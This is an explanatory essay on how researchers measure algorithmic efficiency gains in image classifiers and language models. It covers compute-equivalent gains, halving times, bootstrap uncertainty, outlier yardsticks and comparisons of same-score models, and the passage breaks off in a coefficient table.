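# Uncertainty and outliers in measured algorithmic efficiency gains for vision and language models

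## How algorithmic gains are measured in units of compute

Algorithmic progress in machine learning is improvement in the methods for building and training a model, as distinct from progress that comes from faster chips, bigger budgets or more data. Examples include a different network design, a better rule for adjusting the network during training, and a better split of the compute budget between model size and training data. Since 2020, several research groups have estimated the rate of this progress, first for image classifiers and later for language models, which predict text. They express it as the yearly reduction in the computation needed to train a model to the same standard. The estimates have wide margins of error, and it is also unsettled whether the progress comes from many small improvements or a few large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examine this second question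 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The usual candidates for the large improvements are the transformer, the 2017 network design on which today's language models are based, and compute-optimal scaling, a 2022 method for dividing a compute budget between model size and training data to minimize loss.

### Compute, loss and scaling laws

A neural network computes its output by doing arithmetic on its input with a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers train it by repeatedly running examples through it, comparing its output with the right answer and slightly adjusting the parameters. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For image classifiers, Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, multiplied the operations per training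 image by the number of images in one pass through the training set and the number of passes. For language models, the usual approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). Training a model with one billion parameters on twenty billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

An image classifier's performance is measured by its accuracy, the share of pictures it labels correctly, usually on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. A language model's performance is measured by its loss. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better for both. A model that always assigned the correct token a probability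 of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4.

A scaling law ties performance to resources. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, start from one that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that remains however large the model and its dataset. The other two terms are the reducible loss, which shrinks as parameters and data grow. Their exponents are small, which causes much of the difficulty in measuring algorithmic progress. If, for simplicity, reducible loss is proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.1, doubling compute lowers it by only 7%. A method that lowers reducible loss by 10% at equal compute is then equivalent to using (1/0.9)¹⁰, or 2.9, times the compute. Small errors in measured loss therefore become large errors in the estimated compute gain.

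### The compute-equivalent gain

Hernandez and Brown measured algorithmic progress by holding performance fixed and counting the compute needed to reach it. Computer scientists judge a sorting algorithm by the number of operations it needs to sort a list perfectly, but deep learning has no equivalent perfect result. Papers therefore tend to report gains in accuracy without accounting for the compute used, and equal gains in accuracy are not equivalent. A five-point gain from 89% to 94% roughly halves the errors, while one from 94.99% to 99.99% cuts them about five-hundredfold. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) call an algorithm two times better than another if it reaches the same threshold with half the compute.

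*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) defines a general measure, the compute-equivalent gain, to compare improvements across tests that use different units. Researchers train one model without the improvement and one with it, both using compute C, and measure the improved model's performance, p*. They then estimate C′, the compute the unimproved method would need to reach p*. The gain is C′/C, so it is 5 if the old method needs five times the compute. Both training runs should be compute-optimal, because a baseline with a poor balance of model size and training data wastes compute and exaggerates the gain.

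In practice C′ is hard to determine, since nobody may have trained the large unimproved model. Davidson and colleagues relied on results in other groups' papers and often settled for a lower bound. One of their cases is Minerva, a Google model made by further training an existing model on carefully cleaned scientific papers. The version with 8 billion parameters beat an ordinary 540-billion-parameter model on a hard mathematics test. The larger model had taken about 67 times the compute, so the gain was more than 67. When they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of compute and extrapolated, the estimate for the same test rose to 1,700, and to 1.2 million once the model also took a majority vote over many attempts. They thought some of these figures implausibly high. Such figures arise when extra compute barely improves performance on a test, because any other improvement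 then looks very large in units of compute. This is the first thing to check when looking for outliers in a list of compute-equivalent gains.

The gain can also be defined in two ways. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, measure the compute saved, dividing the compute of a baseline model by that of an equally good but more efficient one. Davidson and colleagues measure how much more compute the old method needs to match the new one. The two ratios are equal only if the gain is the same at every scale. Suppose the new method with 100 units of compute does as well as the old one with 500, but needs 33 units to match the old one with 100. The gain is then 5 by Davidson and colleagues' definition and 3 by Sanderson, Foley and colleagues', and both are valid. Gundlach and colleagues deal with this by treating the gain as a function of compute, so a single multiplier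 is only its value at one chosen point. Some of the largest gains appear to grow with scale.

### Effective compute and halving time

Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the accumulated compute-equivalent gain from better algorithms. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in efficiency to estimate a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute, which they labelled more speculative than the rest of their paper. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) writes the conventional model as C = A·T, where C is an index of capability, T is training compute and A is the quality of algorithms. Growth in A is then the growth in capability that growth in compute does not explain. The paper rejects this model as misspecified because past algorithmic progress has mostly favoured large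 training runs. A 25-fold saving on a small classifier may therefore not carry over to a run thousands of times larger.

The same progress has a second reading. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates both the fall in compute needed for a fixed capability and the rise in capability for a fixed compute budget. Most of the literature uses the fall in compute, and sums it up in a halving time T, the number of months in which better algorithms halve the compute needed for a fixed performance. T is also the doubling time of effective compute. The gain over one year is

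yearly factor = 2^(12/T)

Hernandez and Brown found a halving time T of 16 months for image classifiers, which implies an efficiency gain of 2^0.75, or about 1.7×, per year. Ho and colleagues found a T of roughly 8 months for language models, which implies a gain of 2^1.5, or about 2.8×, per year. Because these gains compound, the choice of T matters far more over a decade than over a year.

| Halving time | Gain in one year | Gain in ten years |
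|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8.0× | about 1 billion× |
| 8 months | 2.8× | about 33,000× |
| 16 months | 1.7× | about 180× |
| 24 months | 1.4× | 32× |

### Three sources of doubt

Individual results are noisy because the language models in Ho and colleagues' data differ in how text was tokenized, cleaned and fed to the model during testing, and each of these choices slightly shifts the reported perplexity. With the exponent of 0.1 used above, a 3% error in reducible loss becomes an error of about a third in compute.

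Even with perfect measurements, a rate that someone fits to a limited set of models would have come out differently with another set. The standard tool for judging this is the bootstrap interval. Given 100 published models, it works like this:

1. Draw 100 models at random from the list, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Fit the same statistical model to this reshuffled list and write down the halving time.
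3. Repeat a thousand times.
4. Sort the thousand halving times and discard the lowest 25 and the highest 25. The range that remains is the 95% bootstrap interval.

The bootstrap does not assume that the estimates follow a normal distribution, which mattered for Erdil and Besiroglu because their estimates were skewed and had more than one peak. They used only 100 resamples, so each end of a 95% interval depends on the two or three most extreme refits. The bootstrap also treats every model as independent evidence, but models from the same paper usually share an approach. Ho and colleagues therefore kept at most three models per paper so that the interval would not be too narrow.

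Resampling cannot show whether the right statistical model was fitted, including whether the scaling exponent varies from one test to another and whether progress acts on parameters, data, or both. Ho and colleagues compared around 90 specifications by hiding one data point at a time and checking how well each specification predicted it. Many did about equally well. The bootstrap interval for their preferred specification ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months, and pooling the ten best specifications widened it to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. The widening reflects specification uncertainty. Adding more AI models of the same kind to the dataset narrows a bootstrap interval fairly reliably, but it reduces specification uncertainty only if the new data distinguish between the rival specifications.

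### Three yardsticks for an outlier

To call a gain an outlier is to call it improbable, and that requires a yardstick.

A residual is the distance between a result and the fitted trend. Erdil and Besiroglu model it as a normally distributed random error whose standard deviation they estimate from the data. If the errors do follow this distribution, about one result in 20 lies more than two standard deviations from the trend, and about one in 370 lies more than three. A list of a hundred models should therefore contain about five results beyond two standard deviations by chance alone.

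Another way to measure a gain is to count how many years of progress at the previous rate it delivers at once. The research group AI Impacts used this measure to study jumps in technologies from bridges to explosives. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a quantity that stands at 600 units and has been growing by two units a year, until an invention five years later raises it to 800. The 200-unit increase equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and subtracting the five years that passed gives a jump of 95 years. The group counts jumps of more than ten years as substantial and those of a hundred or more as large. It calls a jump "robust" only if its researchers judged it a clear departure from an established trend, because a new point can easily miss a line drawn through sparse, noisy data.

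AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers 38 trends, which the group chose because they looked likely to contain jumps. In 20 of them, at least one jump equaled more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off wide interest in deep learning, did not make a jump that large in ImageNet error rate.

When progress is exponential, a gain of g is worth T × log₂(g) months of progress, where T is the halving time in months. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the Ho study, uses the same unit when it equates the transformer with almost two years of progress. The ten-year threshold is much harder to reach in a fast field, since a single innovation needs a gain of about 180× if the halving time is 16 months and about 33,000× if it is 8 months.

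The remaining way to identify an outlier is to compare an innovation with other innovations. The analyst fits a probability distribution to the compute-equivalent gains of the others, leaving out the suspected outlier, and calculates how likely a gain of its size would be. The answer depends heavily on the tail of the distribution, which holds the rare, very large gains and has the least data.

A hypothetical case shows how much the three measures can differ. Suppose a new training method brings a gain of 12×, or 3.6 doublings, in a field with a halving time of eight months. Published models in this field scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of a factor of four in compute. Twenty earlier innovations had a typical gain of 1.4×, and about two thirds of them fell between 1× and 2×. Adopting the method moves a model that would otherwise have been on the trend 1.8 standard deviations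 away from it, which is unremarkable. The gain equals about two and a half years of progress, well short of ten. But on a bell curve fitted to the logarithms of the twenty earlier gains, 12× lies more than six standard deviations out, and the chance that the largest of twenty such gains would reach it is less than one in a hundred million.

These verdicts also depend on the assumptions behind them. If the field's halving time were four years, the same 12× gain would equal fourteen years of progress and easily clear the ten-year threshold. If the logarithms of the gains followed an exponential distribution, with the same average and spread but a fatter tail, the chance of a gain this large would rise to more than one in a hundred. A claim that a breakthrough was or wasn't an outlier therefore means little without a stated yardstick and, for comparisons with other innovations, a stated distribution.

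### What the estimates leave out

Ho and colleagues measure only pre-training, the long initial run in which a language model learns to predict text. They exclude later improvements such as fine-tuning (a short further round of training), better prompts, and programs that search through many candidate answers. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance on some test by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any one of these figures, and the gains are often narrow. For example, a model that has learned to use a calculator is better at arithmetic and little else.

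Fixed-score comparisons also miss the savings that made a score reachable, because they begin only once some model has reached it. Hernandez and Brown give the example of DQN, a 2013 system that learned to play video games. Scaling it up until it played Go at the level of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players, could easily have taken a thousand times more compute or worse. They believe their approach understates progress for this reason. They also left out savings from lower-precision arithmetic and from keeping chips busier, and they counted only the final training run, not the failed and exploratory runs before it. For language models, Ho and colleagues' method cannot distinguish a cleaner set of training text from an algorithm that learns more from the same text, because both reduce the data needed to reach a given loss.

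## Comparing models that reach the same score

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a score that an older model reached, find later models that also reach it, and compare the models' training compute. This requires no scaling law. With several later models, a researcher can plot the logarithm of compute against release date, fit a line and calculate the halving time from its slope. The method needs a score and a compute figure for each model. Given enough time, researchers can measure both for old image classifiers, but outsiders often have to guess the compute used to train recent commercial language models.

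### Image classifiers at AlexNet's accuracy

Hernandez and Brown set the standard example in 2020 by comparing classifiers that matched AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1% on ImageNet. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the classifier's five best guesses. They trained 15 open-source classifiers, including AlexNet, with few changes to the recommended settings, and recorded how many passes through the training set each one needed to reach the target. For a sixteenth, EfficientNet-b0, they used its developers' figures.

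AlexNet needed 90 passes over its training data at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, released in 2019, reached the same score in 4 passes at 0.39 billion operations per image. That is 44 times less compute, which means the compute needed halved every 16 months over seven years. Chips improving at the original pace of Moore's law would have become 11 times more efficient over the same period.

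Five models in turn held the record for the least compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. GoogLeNet (2014) needed 4.3 times less than AlexNet, and later record holders needed 11, 21, 25 and finally 44 times less. GoogLeNet's step was the largest, equal to 34 months of progress at 16 months per halving. It came about two years after AlexNet, so it put the field less than a year ahead of its trend. Measured in years of progress, no step in this series is close to being an outlier. Some newer designs needed more compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy. VGG-11, for example, used 38% more, though its final accuracy was higher.

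Hernandez and Brown gave no confidence interval, and it is hard to see how they could have computed a useful one. A bootstrap over 16 models would leave AlexNet out of about 36% of the resamples and EfficientNet out of just as many, and those two models fix the ends of the line. What the paper offers instead is a set of checks on particular choices:

- AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes. If its developers had stopped there, the measured saving would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.
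- Many models first hit the target at exactly pass 31, when the standard schedule cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) by a factor of ten. Smoothing the schedule often raised the measured efficiency by two to four times, with no meaningful change in final accuracy.
- Only AlexNet had been tuned for AlexNet's accuracy. When Hernandez and Brown shrank a ResNet-50, a much stronger network, to a size that suited the easier target, it became 2.1 times more efficient at reaching it.

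An error of a factor of two to four amounts to one or two of the 4.6 doublings in a 25-fold saving, but it affects the yearly rate much less because the saving accumulated over several years. An error of a factor ε in a saving over t years changes the yearly factor by a factor of only ε^(1/t). The 44-fold saving works out at 1.7× a year, and a fourfold error in either direction would leave that rate between 1.4× and 2.1×. Leaving out EfficientNet, the last model, also makes little difference, since the 25-fold saving by 2018 implies almost the same halving time.

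The number is therefore fairly reliable for reaching 79.1% on ImageNet between 2012 and 2019, but it is less clear whether it holds for anything else. At the level of ResNet-50 (92.9% top-5), Hernandez and Brown found a tenfold reduction in compute in about four years, a halving time of 17 months, and were surprised at how close this was to the figure for 79.1%. They found much faster rates elsewhere, including a 61-fold reduction in three years for machine translation. For the video game Dota 2, OpenAI retrained its system to the same skill two months later with a fifth of the compute, a halving time of 25 days. Hernandez and Brown warned that the game results came from one research group over a short time and belong to a different regime. Some of the compute in the original Dota training was also needed because the game's rules changed during training.

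The measured gain also depends on the unit. Entrants in a public contest cut the cost of reaching the ResNet-50 target 184-fold in less than a year, from $2,323 to $12.60. Most of that reduction came from faster chips, cheaper cloud computing and better use of the hardware, so the studies here count operations instead of dollars.

### Why a harder target gives a faster rate

Erdil and Besiroglu tested how the choice of target affects the result by estimating halving times for five accuracy thresholds. They used the stricter top-1 measure, which counts only the classifier's first guess. AlexNet scores about 63% on this measure. The last column converts each halving time into a yearly reduction in compute.

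| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months | 2.9× |
| 70% | 7.46 months | 3.0× |
| 80% | 6.71 months | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.35 months | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 months | about 250,000× |

Comparing models that reach the same score can produce implausible estimates, such as a 250,000-fold gain in image classifier efficiency in one year, when the target is close to the best score anyone has achieved. Erdil and Besiroglu explain that early models might need arbitrarily large amounts of compute to match today's best, so the method attributes almost all of the gain to algorithms. With an easy target, the method attributes less of the gain to algorithms, because even a poor algorithm can soon reach the target with more compute.

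The compute a new method saves can depend heavily on the target score. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an old method has an error rate of 15% + 25% × C^(−0.3), where C is compute in arbitrary units, and a new method lowers the first term to 10% and changes nothing else. The old method needs 1.8 times as much compute as the new one to reach an error of 40%, 10 times as much to reach 20%, and about 390 times as much to reach 16%. The new method can also reach 15%, which the old method cannot reach with any amount of compute.

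The time window is also shorter. An accuracy of 88% is above the roughly 87% that Erdil and Besiroglu cite for recent top models trained without extra data, so few models can have reached it, and those few must have appeared close together. When t is well below one year, the exponent 1/t turns a modest difference between two models into a very large yearly rate, as it also does for the Dota figure.

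Raising the threshold from 60% to 80% shortens the halving time by only 13%, which fits Hernandez and Brown's finding that the AlexNet and ResNet-50 targets gave nearly the same halving time. The choice of threshold therefore affects the estimate much more near the frontier than far behind it.

This also makes one of Erdil and Besiroglu's explanations doubtful. They fit a halving time of about nine months to all their data, and they attribute part of the gap from Hernandez and Brown's 16 months to the earlier study's easy target. But at a 60% target, slightly easier than AlexNet's level, they report 7.72 months, about half of 16. Differences in the data seem a likelier cause. Hernandez and Brown retrained old designs with modern software, and they believed that their AlexNet started from better initial parameter values than the original, which would make the old model look better than it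 was. Erdil and Besiroglu used published results unchanged and excluded re-implementations. They also excluded networks found by automated architecture search, including EfficientNet, the last point in Hernandez and Brown's series.

Comparing models at a fixed target can also miss progress that only appears at scale. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who shrank a vision transformer to the compute of a 1989 digit-reading network and found that it performed poorly. Transformers do very well in large image models, but a comparison at the old network's level would make them look like a step backwards.

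### Language models at the level of GPT-2 and Gopher

Ho and colleagues tried the same method on language models. They took three reference models, Megatron-LM and GPT-2 from 2019 and Gopher from 2021, collected later models with about the same loss, and fitted a line to their compute. By 2023, models matched the older ones with 5 to 100 times less compute.

| Reference model | Range of loss counted as a match | Halving time | Saving per year |
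|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2.87–3.06 | 14.9 months | 1.7× |
| GPT-2 | 2.79–2.93 | 5.9 months | 4.1× |
| Gopher | 1.87–2.32 | 6.9 months | 3.3× |

Megatron-LM and GPT-2, in the first two rows, came out in the same year. Their loss ranges overlap, so a model with a loss of 2.90 counts as a match for both, but their halving times differ by a factor of 2.5. The two targets are almost equally hard to reach, so the difference must come from which few models happened to fall inside each range.

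The ranges are also wide in terms of compute. In the scaling law that Ho and colleagues fit to their data, loss falls roughly as compute to the power −1/20. Under that law, moving from the top to the bottom of GPT-2's range takes about 2.7 times the compute, and crossing Gopher's range takes about 75 times. A steeper scaling law would shrink these figures. Under their fit, though, two models can both count as equal to Gopher while being several years of algorithmic progress apart, and the dataset ends only two years after Gopher. Ho and colleagues did not rely on the method for their main result, objecting that the answer depends on the reference model and that too few later models have a known compute figure.

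### One scale for many benchmarks

Loss on a standard text is a poor measure of current systems, which people judge by whether they can answer questions, write software or solve mathematical problems. New models soon all score near 100% on tests of those skills. The tests then no longer distinguish between them, so a same-score comparison on any one test covers a year or two at most.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind deal with this by joining many tests into one scale. They assume that each model m has a single capability number C_m, and that each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, which reflects how widely the difficulty of its questions varies:

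score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half when capability matches difficulty. The researchers fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and dropped any model that had results on three benchmarks or fewer. Because many models share benchmarks, two models can have comparable capability numbers without ever having taken the same test. The common-sense reasoning test WinoGrande anchors the scale, with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4, in its March 2023 version, gets a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 gets 2.09, and GPT-5 in its high-effort setting gets 2.65. The equation predicts 83% on WinoGrande for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5, which shows how little of the difference an easy test can register. At the frontier, capability has risen by about 0.55 units a year.

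To turn capability into compute, the researchers add a second equation:

C_m = k × ln(F_m) + b

F_m is the model's training compute, k is how much capability a given increase in compute adds, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from families of models that one developer trained with the same recipe at different sizes, so that b stays constant within a family. Only Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families had enough data, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, which means that doubling compute adds about 0.12 units of capability. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

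All the uncertainty in this figure comes from the exponent k, which was estimated from twelve models. The Llama 2 family has a k of 0.20, which implies a saving of 4× a year. Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which implies 20×, because a lower k means that compute adds less capability and better algorithms must explain more of the rise. Including each family's confidence interval widens the range to 1× to 50×. The researchers say they trust the Llama 3.1 estimate less than the others but found no strong reason to drop it.

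### What the buckets hold

The same paper contains a direct comparison closer to that of Hernandez and Brown, which the researchers used as a check on the fitted estimate. It works like this:

1. Take a narrow band of capability, 0.3 units wide, such as 1.4 to 1.7.
2. Find the first model in the band with a compute estimate.
3. Among later models in the band, keep each one that used less compute than all before it.
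4. If at least three such models exist, fit a line to their compute over time.

| Capability band | Saving per year | Halving time | Models in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8–1.1 | 5× | 5.2 months | 12 |
| 0.9–1.2 | 3× | 7.6 months | 11 |
| 1.2–1.5 | 400× | 1.4 months | 9 |
| 1.3–1.6 | 300× | 1.5 months | 7 |
| 1.4–1.7 | 10× | 3.6 months | 12 |
| 1.7–2.0 | 40× | 2.3 months | 10 |
| 1.8–2.1 | 20× | 2.8 months | 8 |
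| 1.9–2.2 | 10× | 3.6 months | 9 |
| 2.0–2.3 | 2× | 12 months | 8 |
| 2.1–2.4 | 2× | 12 months | 6 |

The median estimate is 10× a year, with outliers of 300× and 400×. The 300× estimate is for the capability band from 1.3 to 1.6. The band from 1.4 to 1.7 shares two thirds of that range, but its estimate is only 10×. A real burst of progress at that level of capability should appear in both. The bands are also wide by the paper's own measure. With k at 0.168, crossing 0.3 units takes about six times the compute, which equals a full year of algorithmic progress under the central estimate.

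The researchers also compared models trained with similar amounts of compute. For 19 bands of training compute, each a factor of two wide, they measured how fast capability rose among the leading models. Each band held between 3 and 10 models, and the gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of 0.4. Converted with the same k, the median corresponds to about 11× a year, close to the other direct estimate. Capability rose very fast, at 1.2 units a year, in the two highest compute bands, around 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but each of those bands holds only three models.

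Several other versions of the analysis appear in the paper, all on much the same data.

| Method in *A Rosetta Stone* | Saving per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from Llama families, most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
| k from Llama families, models with the best algorithms | 9× | 3–40× |
| Distilled models and a Qwen 2.5 family added | 5× | 2–40× |
| k from all models, most capable models | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
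| k from all models, models with the best algorithms | 3.5× | 2.6–4.8× |
| One regression on compute and release date | 20× | 7–40× |
| Capability bands, median | 10× | 2–400× |

The central estimates range from 2.7× to 20×, depending on the specification. The narrowest range, 2.6× to 4.8×, is no more reliable than the others. It comes from fitting k to all models at once. Newer models have both more compute and better algorithms, so this fit attributes some of the algorithmic gains to compute. Using more data narrows the interval but does not remove this bias, and the researchers expect the estimate to be too low.

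### Guessed compute and short windows

Most of the strongest language models since 2023 are closed, and their developers seldom publish training compute. Outsiders estimate it from the size of the model or from the number of chips and the length of the run. Erdil and Besiroglu describe the second method for image models, which multiplies training time by the number of chips, their peak speed and the share of that speed actually used. Where they did not know the share, they often assumed 30%. If the true share was 60%, the model used twice as much compute as estimated.

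Such an error matters less over Hernandez and Brown's seven-year window than over the much shorter windows of recent comparisons. If one compute figure is wrong by a factor of three, the estimated yearly saving is distorted by 17% over seven years, by 73% over two years, and by a factor of nine over six months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes an extreme case. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. The more sensible reading is that xAI used far more compute than it needed to. Treating the difference as a month of algorithmic progress would imply a 244 million-fold gain (5¹²) per year.

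Errors in estimated compute add noise to the measured efficiency gain and also bias it upwards, because the method keeps only models that set a new low in compute. If ten models used exactly the same algorithms and compute, and outside estimates of that compute scattered around the truth by a factor of two (one standard deviation), the lowest estimate would on average be nearly a factor of three below the first. If all ten models appeared within a year, the method would show a saving of about 3× a year despite no algorithmic progress. Models with overstated compute drop out unless they come first, in which case they make the later fall look steeper. This gives a reason to expect recent estimates of efficiency gains to err upwards, though it doesn't prove that they are mostly noise.

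Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, also distorts the compute figures, because the small model's training compute omits the compute used for the larger one. The Rosetta Stone paper excludes distilled models from its main analysis but notes that outsiders often cannot tell which models are distilled. Including them lowered the central estimate only from 6× to 5×.

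### Catching up and pushing the frontier

The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, reports a still higher figure. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that, for models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by 16× to 60× a year, halving every two to three months. The method is similar to the capability bands above. For each of several capability levels, it fits a line to the models that reached that level with the least compute so far. The median slope across levels gives 16×, and a weighted mean gives 60×. This gap suggests that a few very steep slopes raise the mean, much as the 300× and 400× bands would raise an average in the Rosetta Stone data. The author expects a lower rate than 60×, about 20× a year, with an 80%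 interval from 2× to 200×.

Comparing models that reach the same score measures catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to reach a level that someone has already reached. Frontier progress is how much further the largest training runs get because their algorithms are better. Unlike the first developer to reach a level, one who is catching up knows that it is attainable, can distil from models that have already reached it, and can aim at the tests that define it.

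The numbers from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* allow a rough check on whether the rates for catching up and for moving the frontier could be equal. At a k of 0.168, a 60× yearly saving is worth 0.69 units of capability a year. But frontier capability has grown by only 0.55 units a year, and some of that came from larger training runs. The researchers found a possible speed-up to about 0.69 units a year from April 2024, although their detection method raised a false alarm in 38% of simulated histories with no speed-up. Even at the faster pace, a 60× rate at the frontier would account for all the growth in capability, leaving none to attribute to increased compute. Either compute matters much less than the average k implies, as the Llama 3.1 family would suggest, or catching up is a good deal faster than moving the frontier. The second seems more likely. If so, multiplying a frontier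 developer's budget by 60 a year would overstate its effective compute.

The two rates also differ when a new method changes k instead of b. Suppose an invention raises k from 0.15 to 0.17, and the old and new methods perform equally well at 10²¹ FLOP. The new method then saves 1.7× at the performance the old method reaches with 10²³ FLOP, and 3.9× at the performance it reaches with 10²⁶. An analyst who keeps comparing larger and larger models with the old method will record further savings every year, even though nobody has invented anything since. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* summarizes Gundlach and colleagues as arguing that one early improvement can look like a steady flow of new ones in this way. The Rosetta Stone researchers assume that k stays fixed over time, and say that they lack the data to test this.

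### Replies and later estimates

In the LessWrong replies to MIRI's post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic discussed the closed models that the analysis leaves out because nobody has good compute figures for them. The critic expected the omission to bias the estimate downwards in most cases, except where it makes the line begin with a model like Grok, which would have used an unusual amount of compute for its level. The post's author replied that the slopes are steep even at levels without the questionable models, and gave three that work out to compute reductions of 16× to 26× a year. The critic found these reasonable, or slightly high, as a measure of how fast the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score is falling.

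The critic still thought these comparisons overstated catch-up progress because later developers tune their models harder for well-known benchmarks, and test questions may leak into training data over time. Newer models are also more likely to have had reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. The author replied that reasoning training is an algorithmic advance, as the transformer was. That is fair up to a point, but a reasoning model also uses far more compute when it answers, so part of the apparent saving in training compute has only moved to the answering stage. A measure that includes only training compute counts the whole saving as progress.

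Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the Rosetta Stone paper, agreed in the discussion that 3× a year is too low for catch-up progress. The post's author had previously held that figure but gave it up, partly because it covers only pre-training. The new results pointed to roughly 10× to 30× a year. The two sides disagree more about how far to trust such an unreliable method than about the central figure.

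Agreement between published figures can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three well-known estimates, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The 8-month figure is Ho and colleagues' result for pre-training. The 6-month figure comes from a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The 7½-month figure comes from the falling price of using open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. Because these are three different quantities, and one of them is a guess, their closeness is weak evidence that any of them is right.

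Anson Ho, who led both the 2024 language-model study and the Rosetta Stone paper, reviewed the field in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). He concludes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more, and that most of the improvement may come from better training data instead of better algorithms. Comparing models at the same score cannot separate these two effects. Ho also warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten, roughly the gap between the Rosetta Stone paper's 6× and the 60× in MIRI's title.

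## Trends fitted to published image classifiers

A comparison at one fixed score uses only the few models that reached it. To include classifiers of every size, date and score, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a single equation to 124 of them. The equation predicts a model's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet from its release year, its training compute and the number of images in its training set. Most papers do not report total training compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu often calculated it by counting operations, much as Hernandez and Brown did. For each training image they counted three times the operations needed to classify it, because calculating the adjustments to the parameters takes about twice as many operations as producing the output. They used at most three models from any one paper.

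### Accuracy as a product of two sigmoids

The equation has this form:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × ln(images)

σ is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which runs from 0 to 1. Compute and images are in units of AlexNet, which used 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and 1.28 million images, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. The coefficient α_compute is the benefit of more compute, and α_year is the benefit of being a year newer with the same compute. C is therefore a constant plus α_compute times the logarithm of effective compute. D does the same job for data.

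Because the two sigmoids multiply, predicted accuracy cannot exceed either one. For AlexNet, the fitted coefficients give a σ(C) of 0.71 and a σ(D) of 0.86, so the predicted accuracy is 61%, close to the actual 63%. Unlimited compute would raise σ(C) to 1 and predicted accuracy to 86%. Raising accuracy further would take more images or a later year's methods for learning from them.

When C and D are both large, the error rate is roughly the sum of a term that shrinks with compute and a term that shrinks with data. This resembles the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published for language models, but Erdil and Besiroglu use compute instead of the number of parameters, because compute fitted better. They also let both terms shrink from year to year as algorithms improve.

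The equation has seven parameters, including the size of the random error, and 124 models are not enough to determine all of them. The data terms are the least well determined. In the LessWrong discussion *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, one of the paper's two authors explained that more than half of the models trained on the same set of images. Most of the others first trained on a larger collection and then fine-tuned on the standard one, which is not the same as having more images of the same kind. A correction for this difference did not improve the statistical model.

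When they fitted the equation without constraints, the data coefficients took unrealistic values in about 5% of resamples. They therefore gave each coefficient a bell-curve prior centred on zero, which penalises large values, and chose its width with the same kind of leave-one-model-out check that Ho and colleagues used to compare specifications. These priors could bias the halving time in either direction. Pulling α_year towards zero lengthens it, while pulling α_compute towards zero shortens it by making each year of progress equivalent to more compute.

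### From coefficients to a halving time

| Coefficient | Estimate | Bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|
| α_compute | 0.154 | 0.075 to 0.229 |
| α_year | 0.159 | 0.028 to 0.212 |
| β_data | 0.063 | 0.038 to 0.089 |
| β_year | 0.019 | −0.036 to 0.089 |

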